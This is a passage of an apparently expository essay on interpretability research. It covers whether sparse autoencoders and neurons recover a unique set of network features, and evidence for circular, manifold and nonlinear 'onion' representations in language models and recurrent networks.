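The shiny pipe illustrates a general reply to the view that features depend on purpose. Descriptions that fit the same data can lead to different predictions about new inputs or about the effects of changing the activations, and testing the network then shows which description is right.

Suppose two networks give identical answers for red eggs, blue eggs and blue cubes, and neither has seen a red cube. One computes its answers from colour and shape, while the other has memorised the three types of object. If researchers combine the first network's colour activations from a picture of a red egg with its shape activations from a picture of a blue cube, it will answer "red cube". There is no reason to expect that answer from the second network, which has no separate colour and shape activations to combine. The layer being studied has features for colour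 and shape in the first network but not in the second, whatever the purpose of the description.

This reply refutes the extreme view that the choice of features is only a matter of taste, but it does not show that each network has one correct set. In modular addition, for example, the descriptions in terms of angles and of rectangles can both be right. Researchers can't settle the choice by predictive accuracy alone, because the complete list of weights predicts everything the network will do, and nobody would call it a list of features. A useful description has to leave things out, and how much error is acceptable depends on the purpose.

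Features could depend on purpose in the same way that colour words do. Räz describes research on why languages divide the colours differently, some with many words and others with few. The researchers calculated the most accurate way to divide the colours for a given degree of simplicity, and the results closely matched the divisions in real languages. A society's needs may determine how finely its language divides the colours, but at any given level of detail, some boundaries are better than others.

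Barez and colleagues leave the matter open in their survey's section "Interpretation vs. Truth: The Ontology Question". They note that calling something a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective choice, and that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour while fitting all the observed causes and effects. They ask whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations or expect to find only one. Yet in the next section they warn that an autoencoder may find features that do not exist in the original network, which makes sense only if at least some descriptions of the network are wrong.

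The view that features depend on purpose is closer than it first appears to the view that they can be defined without human interpretation. People choose the question and how much error to accept, but the network determines which descriptions answer that question well. If the same way of dividing the network into features worked best for most of the questions researchers ask, the dependence on purpose would matter little in practice.

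## Does one decomposition stand out from the rest?

If one decomposition of a network worked best for nearly every purpose, different ways of looking for it should find much the same atoms. Smith argued similarly in the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that strong versions of the linear representation hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features, which a wide enough or well-tuned enough autoencoder should find. In 2024 Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Researchers have since tested the prediction by changing the random seed, the dictionary size and the training data.

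### Different seeds, different atoms

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in the seed. Each had about 32,000 atoms, and both received the same activations, in the same order, from one MLP of Pythia 160M. An algorithm then paired each atom in one dictionary with an atom in the other, so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. Similarity was measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Paulo and Belrose counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

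Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders shared only 42% of their atoms. When they trained nine, about 35% of the atoms in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 atoms, trained on an MLP in the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their atoms, while longer training increased the fraction. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty shared more than Top-k ones.

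Many of the unshared atoms made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. So an atom can be easy to understand even if other training runs wouldn't find it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Their results don't rule out such a list, because the training loss has many local minima, and different seeds could lead to different imperfect solutions even if there were a single best dictionary.

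In a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a more stable core of atoms. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. On average, an atom from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most atoms had a match in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable atoms were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of spelling. Removing unstable atoms did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms.

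The individual directions of the unstable atoms changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, so the atoms were not just noise. Similarly, two pairs of axes drawn on a sheet of paper can have no axis in common and still describe the same plane. In such a region, the subspace is reproducible, but the choice of atoms within it is arbitrary.

### Splitting, absorption and further decomposition

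Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the atoms. A small dictionary might have one atom for mathematics, which splits into "algebra" and "geometry" in a larger one. This would be harmless if the larger dictionary also kept an atom that covered all of mathematics, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that such broad atoms often fail to activate on some inputs they should cover.

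Researchers found an example of what they call feature absorption in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The main atom for words beginning with S is inactive on "short", but the more specific atom for "short" contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as in the main atom, but the "short" atom is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" atom strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S component from the atom.

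Chanin and colleagues showed the cause with a toy model. They generated data from four known features, and an autoencoder with four atoms recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only with the first, just as "short" can occur only with "starts with S", the autoencoder instead learned one atom for the first feature without the second, and another for both together. When both features occur, this reconstructs the data perfectly with one active atom instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. An autoencoder can therefore miss the true features even if they exist and are all linear. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

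Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether atoms are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 atoms, and inserted atoms from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these atoms improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary, and some resembled several of its atoms, as if the larger autoencoder had merged them.

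To find out whether atoms have parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 atoms. This "meta-SAE" had a dictionary of 2,304 directions and described each atom with about four of them. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

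This is good evidence that the directions of related atoms overlap systematically, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is not a unit. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The network could also have one circuit that reads "scientist" and another that reads the whole Einstein direction, like the two circuits in the bear example. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which fits the view that features depend on purpose.

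### A theory of atomic features

All these results are about what autoencoders learn. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that a network could still have a single correct set of features, of which each autoencoder recovers a part. They start from a postulate:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is a text and f(x) is the list of numbers that represents it. Each column of the table A is a direction of length 1, and z(x) lists the strengths of these directions, which cannot be negative. There are M directions, and at most K are active for any one text. We call these directions the true atoms, to distinguish them from the atoms an autoencoder learns.

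The postulate also requires that the strengths can be recovered from the activations. For every combination v of at most 2K atoms,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where γ is a fixed positive number. This prevents two different codes, each with at most K active atoms, from producing the same activations. If they did, the difference between the codes would be a combination of at most 2K atoms that added up to zero.

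The postulate is a strict version of the strong linear representation hypothesis, since it has to hold exactly for every text. Peng and colleagues do not prove it, but work out what would follow from it. Suppose someone proposes another dictionary that also describes the activations exactly, with m atoms of which at most k are active at once. Peng and colleagues call it efficient if it meets at least one of these conditions:

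- It has the same size and the same limit on active atoms (m = M and k = K).
- It needs fewer active atoms (k < K).
- It is smaller and needs less than twice as many active atoms (m < M and k < 2K).

Their theorem also requires the representation to be rich. Roughly, this means that every set of K true atoms occurs together in many different proportions. More precisely, for any K atoms, each text that activates only those atoms gives a point in K-dimensional space, whose coordinates are the atoms' strengths. The representation is rich if, for every choice of K atoms, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces together contain all these points. If K is 2, for example, the points lie in a plane, and the condition is that no finite number of lines through the origin can cover them.

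By the theorem, if the representation is rich, every efficient dictionary is the same as the true one, except perhaps for the order of the atoms. No other dictionary can describe every text with fewer active atoms, and a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many for some texts.

To see why in the simplest case, suppose K is 2 and a rival dictionary also uses two atoms at a time. The true atoms a₁ and a₂ produce points throughout a plane. The rival has finitely many pairs of atoms, and each pair spans one plane. Because of richness, one pair must span the plane of a₁ and a₂, and another must span the plane of a₁ and a₃. These planes meet in a line along a₁, so the two pairs must share an atom that points along a₁. The same argument identifies every other atom. The proof is harder for rivals with fewer atoms.

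This defines a feature, without relying on human interpretation, as a member of the one efficient dictionary. It also picks out a single set of features, which the earlier definitions could not do without further choices. But it does so only for networks that satisfy the postulate and the richness condition.

### Six atoms or nine?

Smith's example of the coloured shapes shows why the theorem needs the richness condition. A network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions and uses two at a time, so M is 6 and K is 2. The rival dictionary has nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "red circle", and uses one at a time, so m is 9 and k is 1. It is efficient because it needs fewer active atoms. It also describes the pictures exactly if every colour and shape is either fully present or absent, even though the theorem would seem to rule out such a dictionary.

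The theorem does not apply because the representation is not rich. For the pair "red" and "circle", both strengths are always 1, so the only point is (1, 1), and a single line through the origin covers it. For "red" and "blue", there are no points because no picture has two colours.

Now suppose the strengths vary independently, because the colour can be vivid or pale and the outline sharp or blurred. One red circle might have strengths of 1 for red and 0.5 for circle, and another might have 0.5 and 1. These lie in different directions, so one "red circle" atom can't reproduce both. If the atom is an equal mixture, its closest match to the first picture has strengths of 0.75 for each, which leaves a tenth of the picture's squared length unexplained. More atoms could be added for other proportions, but a finite dictionary that uses one atom at a time can cover only a finite number of them.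 The six original atoms still describe every picture exactly.

The representation is still not rich, because red and blue never occur together, but in this example the six atoms are now the only efficient dictionary. The plane of "red" and "circle" meets the plane of "red" and "square" along the red direction, so the argument from the proof still identifies each atom. Fewer than six atoms could not work, because the pictures now vary in six independent directions. Richness is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Here, the independent variation in strength rules out the nine atoms.

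How often real features vary in strength is an empirical question. A text can be more or less formal, but a word either is the word "short" or is not. Absorption also depends on this variation. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, every active feature had a strength of exactly 1, so one atom could represent the specific feature and the general one together. If the specific feature were sometimes stronger than the general one, the merged atom would add too much of the general direction. The autoencoder could not subtract the excess, because strengths cannot be negative.

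Richness is also an idealisation for any model with a limited input length. Such a model can receive only a finite number of texts, so there are only finitely many points, and a finite number of lines can always cover them.

### What a limited dictionary should recover

An autoencoder never describes the activations exactly, and it may have far fewer atoms than the network. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about approximate dictionaries of limited size. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which true atom i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. If a dictionary of m atoms has an error within a fixed factor of the lowest possible, it will recover every atom for which

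pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the list of recovered atoms extends from the most common towards rarer ones. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It assumes that the strengths vary continuously, that no atom is always accompanied by some other atom, and that the autoencoder may use exactly K atoms at a time.

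The theorem's guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms covered grows with the square root of the size of the dictionary. For a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, that is about 360 times an unknown constant. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies and may explain why broad atoms split. Suppose the true atoms include "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet is a dog or a cat. An autoencoder with room for only one of these atoms will learn a mixture that is active for all pets. With room for two, it will learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single atom is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn an atom for each. The theory predicts that a broad atom may disappear as the dictionary grows but should return once it is large enough.

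### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers so that a search engine, for instance, can compare it with other texts. The researchers trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the embeddings of about 90 million texts.

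They first counted how many atoms from a small dictionary had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. For the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, about 70% did. The table also gives results for two other sizes and for a comparison between two autoencoders of the same size with different seeds.

| Atoms in the dictionary | Matched with another seed (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Gemini) | Matched at every larger size (Nemotron) |
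|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

A cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard. In the example of the coloured shapes, "red" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.71, so they would count as a match even though "red circle" merges two features. Peng and colleagues also compared when atoms were active, which is a better test for mergers. If all nine combinations are equally common, the activity of "red" and "red circle" has a correlation of only 0.5. At a correlation threshold of 0.7, 59.7% of the 4,096 Gemini atoms and 66.4% of the Nemotron atoms still had matches at every larger size, so mergers can't explain most of the agreement.

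The second test varied the data. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on five collections of texts, including some built from Wikipedia and some without it. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of collections. For comparison, they also ran principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of these directions matched, and the median was 1%. Some of the collections overlapped, but the low figures for principal components suggest that similar data do not explain all of the agreement between autoencoders.

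For the third test, the researchers looked for atoms that matched known hierarchies: the first letters of words, countries and continents, and the classification of species. On average, the two largest dictionaries did best at every level. Some broad atoms also disappeared and returned as predicted. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, one atom was active on at least 88% of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the best atom for words starting with "a" was active on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups. With 131,072 atoms, the best atom was active on at least 93% of each group. However, this pattern vanished when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many active atoms as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mainly from forcing the autoencoders to use too few atoms at once.

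### What remains unmatched

Nearly a third of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries, and more than half of those in the 32,768-atom ones, had no match at some larger size. Peng and colleagues attribute such cases to "molecules", learned directions that mix several true atoms. One atom in a small Gemini dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate atoms for these. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers used the largest dictionary's atoms as stand-ins for the true ones, and a still larger dictionary might split those too.

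Nobody knows M, K or C for a real model, so the theory does not predict how closely autoencoders should agree, such as whether 40% or 90% of the atoms should persist. A network could also pass the tests if it stored its most common features as directions and the rest of its information in some other way. The tests are good evidence for a reproducible core of linear features, but they do not show that the core accounts for everything, which the postulate requires.

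The results also do not show that generative models have such atoms. An embedding model's output summarises a finished text, and its training rewards putting related texts close together. A generative model has activations for every token at every layer, and it uses them to compute the next token. These activations may include temporary quantities, such as Smith's loop counter, or copies of information from earlier tokens. An embedding's atoms could therefore be excellent categories for texts without being variables in any computation. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural place for further tests. Results from generative models are mixed. Agreement was 30% between two seeds in Llama 3 8B and averaged 75% in GPT-2, but the two studies used different matching rules.

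### Audits with known features

Agreement between autoencoders does not prove that they are right, since they could all make the same mistake. Researchers can directly check whether autoencoders found the true features only if they know what those features are, as Korznikov and colleagues did in their synthetic test. Autoencoders did badly in that test, but another audit shows how much such a result can depend on the settings.

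Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network like the ones in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It had 8 dimensions for 32 features and represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained Top-k autoencoders with 128 atoms on its activations. With four active atoms, the autoencoders learned a direction very close to each of the 22 features. With 13, they did so for only 11% of the features, although their reconstruction error was more than 30 times lower. An input contained fewer than two features on average, so 13 active atoms left much room for arbitrary combinations. This supports Peng and colleagues' warning that the number of active atoms must be right. Researchers can't choose that number by minimizing error, and in a language model they have no list of true features to check against.

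An atom could also have the right direction but never be active when its feature was present. Bal checked the matched atoms for this and found that 2 of the 22 were never active when their features were present in a well-trained autoencoder. In a poorly trained one, 17 never were, including some whose directions were almost perfect.

One cause is the arrangement from the 2022 experiment in which two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Like many researchers, Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when looking for matches, so an atom that points along the first feature also counts as a match for the second. But an atom's strength can't be negative, so this one is active only for the first feature. Someone who used the atom to monitor the second feature would never detect it, though changing the activations along the atom's direction would still steer that feature. Peng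 and colleagues required the signs to agree when they compared autoencoders, so this error does not affect their figures.

Bal also used 83 concepts to test a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Only seven concepts had a closely matching atom, and one of those atoms was never active for its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in language models.

### Neurons as the units

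An autoencoder adds a second network, with its own seed, size and level of sparsity. A model's neurons do not depend on these choices, so they offer a different answer to the problem of uniqueness. If Cammarata is right that most neuron poles have one main function, the best decomposition of an MLP may be into its own neurons. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once supports this.

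A small example shows why the nonlinear function gives neurons a special status. Suppose two neurons receive the values 1 and −1. A ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we rotated the pair by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotated it back afterwards, we would get 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the network would compute something else.

However, being unique does not make a decomposition useful. A computer has a unique list of transistors, but few people would explain a spreadsheet program in terms of them. In the modular-addition networks, each neuron contributed one narrow rectangle to an integral, but for many questions the angle that the neurons computed together was the more useful unit. The case for neurons therefore rests on Arora and colleagues' finding that they are a sparse basis, and on the evidence that each neuron has one main function. Nanda's objection about loose definitions can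 be raised against that evidence.

Even if every neuron had one function, a concept could involve many neurons. For example, forty neurons might each respond to a different aspect of French, and a later layer might use only their combined effect. "French" would then be a direction across the forty neurons, so it would not appear in a list of individual neurons.

The neuron results and the atomic theory are compatible because they apply to different parts of a model. MLP neurons could have one function each while the residual stream stores many more atoms than it has dimensions. Each neuron adds its output to the residual stream along a fixed direction. Researchers could therefore train autoencoders with many seeds and sizes on a generative model's residual stream, and check whether the atoms that recur across seeds and sizes line up with the output directions of single neurons.

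## Are all features single directions?

Autoencoder atoms and neurons are both single directions, so comparing them cannot show whether a network also has features that need two or more directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues define such features and then search for them.

### When two directions form one feature

Anyone can pair two directions and call the result a two-dimensional feature, so a useful definition has to exclude arbitrary pairs. Engels and colleagues define a feature f with d dimensions as a function that gives a list of d numbers for each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

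1. The parts are independent: p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). Knowing one part then reveals nothing about the other.
2. The parts do not occur together: p(a, b) = w × p₁(a) × δ(b) + (1 − w) × p₂(a, b). Here δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, w is between 0 and 1, and p₁(a) × δ(b) and p₂ never cover the same point.

The latitude and longitude of a place might meet the first condition, and dog breeds with one direction each might meet the second. A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation and shift.

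Suppose a network places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The two coordinates depend on each other, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0. The circle also cannot be split into parts that mostly occur separately, because a straight line passes through at most two of the seven points.

Real data rarely fit either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each:

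S(f) = min I(a; b)

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε × size of (v·f + c))

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, and S is its lowest value over all rotations. M is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. The direction v and the offset c set the band's position. "Size" is the root mean square, and ε is 0.1. A feature is a good candidate for irreducibility if S is high and M is low.

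These formulas do not involve human understanding, and they exclude many pairs of directions. However, the result depends on the data and not on how the network uses the feature. Suppose a network stores a town's temperature and its hours of sunshine along two directions, and a different circuit reads each one. If the two quantities depend on each other in a way that no rotation removes, the definition may count them as one feature, even though no circuit uses them together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "purely statistical" and that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

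### Circles for weekdays and months

An autoencoder can help find circles because it tends to spread many atoms around them. Suppose it has four atoms, pointing right, up, left and down. Reconstructing a point halfway between "right" and "up" takes both atoms at strength 0.71, so the sparsity penalty is 1.41λ. An extra atom in exactly that direction would lower the penalty to λ. A large dictionary will therefore represent one circle with several atoms that point in similar directions.

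Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes the points formed. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and another for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. When they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 atoms by irreducibility, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They did not know why they found so few other interpretable examples. There may be few, the method may miss some, or people may fail to recognise them.

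The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would produce. Finding a circle in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model can calculate with it.

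In the two larger models, the researchers changed the activations at the token that names the starting day or month. They moved the point on the circle from, say, Monday to Thursday, and replaced everything else in the activations with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations with those from a prompt about Thursday, so the circle carried nearly all the information about the starting day the model needed. In Mistral 7B, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

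### The circle is not always where the sum happens

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It does not move six steps around the circle of months, as one might expect.

The model does the addition at the last token, in layer 18. The researchers could not reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model had often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong, as in "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30.

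Feucht and colleagues traced most of this layer's computation to 28 MLP neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons write to circles that the model uses to calculate. These circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share one point.

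This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting day before the model had added anything. But it weakens Engels and colleagues' conclusion that the calendar circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. The decimal circles may not be universal either. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found that in Gemma4-12B-it, the 11 directions closest to such circles accounted for only 23% of the effect of changing the relevant activations, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

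### Olah's revised definition

The first version of the work on circles prompted Olah's July 2024 note for Anthropic, which separated linearity from the number of dimensions. In his revised sense, a feature may have several dimensions, and a representation is linear if the contributions of different features add together and strengthening a feature scales its contribution proportionally without changing its meaning. For example, if Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday at double strength is at (1.24, 1.56).

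Each point on the circle lies on a ray from the origin, so the whole feature is a continuous collection of rays. Olah suggested that such a feature is more natural than a set of separate directions if the points between the named ones also mean something, for instance if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday towards the previous or the next day. They accepted Olah's distinction and changed their paper's title, which originally said that not all features are "linear".

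Smith was less willing to revise the hypothesis. In the discussion of his essay, he cited the circles as evidence that the model of one-dimensional features is incomplete. He compared attempts to express the circles as independent directions to epicycles, the extra circular motions that astronomers once added to save the theory that the planets orbit the Earth. He also said that someone could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, and that this is a common move.

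The worry is justified if a feature can have any number of dimensions and any shape, because a layer's whole activation space could then count as one feature. Olah's version is more specific and rules out the code that packs two numbers into the decimal places of a single number, since doubling the packed number does not double both quantities. Researchers can therefore still test this refined hypothesis, although adopting it means accepting that the original claim about single directions was wrong.

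The concession matters most for the monosemanticity assumption. Two fixed directions can describe the weekday circle exactly if their strengths can be negative, but neither has a clear meaning on its own. For example, a value of 0.62 along the first fits both Tuesday and Sunday. Seven directions, one for each day, would be easy to label, but the labels would leave out the order of the days. And if every ray counts as a feature, there are infinitely many, so it makes no sense to ask how many features an autoencoder has missed.

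Neighbouring rays are also hard to tell apart. A circuit that reads the Tuesday direction will register Monday at 62% of its strength. With twelve months on a circle, it will register a neighbouring month at 87%. Olah considered adding a third requirement, that later layers can recover a feature's strength with a nearly linear calculation, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* treats this requirement as a separate claim, which it calls linear accessibility.

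### Curves and surfaces

A circle is an example of a manifold, a curve or surface that looks flat from close up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. They propose modelling activations as a sum of points on a few manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, this model reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

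A curve in the activations may simply reflect the training data. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites research that found the same geometry for months and years in word2vec, an early method for learning word embeddings, and traced it to patterns of word co-occurrence. Researchers therefore need to test whether a model uses the curve.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations from one value to another, either along the curve through the values in between or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas on the straight line it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. By the researchers' measure, the outputs along the curve were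 on average 2.8 times closer to those the model produces without intervention.

Both paths start and end at the same points, so the experiment does not show that straight-line steering misses its target. If the days lay on a flat circle, the straight line from Monday to Wednesday would pass through the Tuesday direction at 62% of full strength. If the model treated this as a weaker Tuesday, as Olah's second property requires, "Tuesday" should appear on the way, but straight-line steering jumps past it. Either the real curve bends through more than two dimensions, or strength and meaning are not fully separate. The first explanation is plausible because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves in 64 dimensions.

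Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a model computes with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents its count of the characters so far on a curved manifold. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, then "twist" the manifold to estimate how much room is left. The final decision needs only a linear boundary, so the calculation uses both curved and linear representations.

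### What autoencoders do with a curve

An autoencoder could represent a curve with a small group of atoms that are all active for every point on it, or with many atoms that each cover a short stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found an inefficient mixture of the two, with many partly redundant atoms for each curve. For the curve of years, some atoms responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

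Such an atom can have a sensible label, like "years ending in 7", that doesn't show it is part of a larger structure. Different sets of atoms can also cover the same curve equally well, which may be one reason autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different atoms.

Finding the groups afterwards is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues took three atoms from each of three known manifolds and compared five ways of grouping them. Similarity of direction, the method that had revealed the weekday circle, failed to recover the groups. Measures of which atoms are often or rarely active together did much better, and one of them also led to a previously unknown manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Engels and colleagues, who used similarity of direction, may therefore have missed many multidimensional features.

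Tiling a manifold could also use up an autoencoder's dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated an autoencoder with 100 million atoms on data whose most common feature was a manifold. In the worst case, it learned only 3 million features, because placing more atoms on the manifold lowered the loss more than learning rare features did. In their small experiments, this problem disappeared when the points on the manifold varied in distance from the origin, as they would if features vary in strength. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case is closer to real models.

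### A representation that breaks the scaling rule

Barez and colleagues cite six works as counterexamples to the claim that all representations are linear. At least four of them involve circles or other curves, most of which Olah's definition can accommodate. The clearest exception is *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024).

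One study examined gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and store their memory in a single list of numbers. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. A separate direction for each token in each position would require 270 directions. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers, instead used one direction for each token and encoded its position by scaling that direction by a different amount.

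Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence B, A, B then becomes

1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01)

The network outputs B, the largest component, and subtracts it at scale 1, which leaves (0.1, 0.01). It then outputs A and subtracts that, which leaves the last B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The contributions still add together, but scaling changes their meaning, so B at a hundredth of its original strength represents a B in third place rather than a weaker B in first place.

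The researchers tested three accounts by trying to replace tokens in the network's memory. The table shows how often the network then repeated the intended sequence.

| Numbers in memory | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
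| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also worked on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion. The argument that the small networks use one also depends on the failure of both linear accounts. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once failed on networks with 64 numbers in their hidden state, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

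This result refutes the claim that neural networks in general learn only linear representations, even in Olah's broader sense. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the task was artificial, the larger networks tended to use linear subspaces, and an onion is useful only for recalling items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they note that large language models also have to fit many features into limited space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists another nonlinear candidate, "centroid affinity", which one study reported for the token "an" in GPT-2 Large.

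Researchers using the usual tools could easily overlook codes of this kind. An autoencoder with one atom for A and one for B would reconstruct (0.1, 1.01) perfectly, and both atoms would have accurate labels. The B atom would be strongly active and the A atom weakly active, but someone who read strength as intensity would not discover that the sequence ended with a second B.

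## Can a network use features that humans cannot interpret?

The onion code was easy to misread, but researchers could recover the whole sequence once they had worked out the scheme. A network might also have features that people could not make sense of even after locating them exactly. Commenters on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discussed this possibility. A reply to the remark that existing techniques can't separate a failure of linearity from a failure of interpretation asked whether any experiment could, even in principle. Another commenter answered that researchers first need a good definition of "feature" that does not rely on human interpretation, and that this definition will likely include features people can't interpret.

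The commenter gave no argument for this prediction, but it is reasonable. A human-independent definition selects parts of a network by standards such as causal role or description length, not by how easily people can understand them. If every selected part turned out to be understandable, we would need an explanation, such as that language models learn from human writing.

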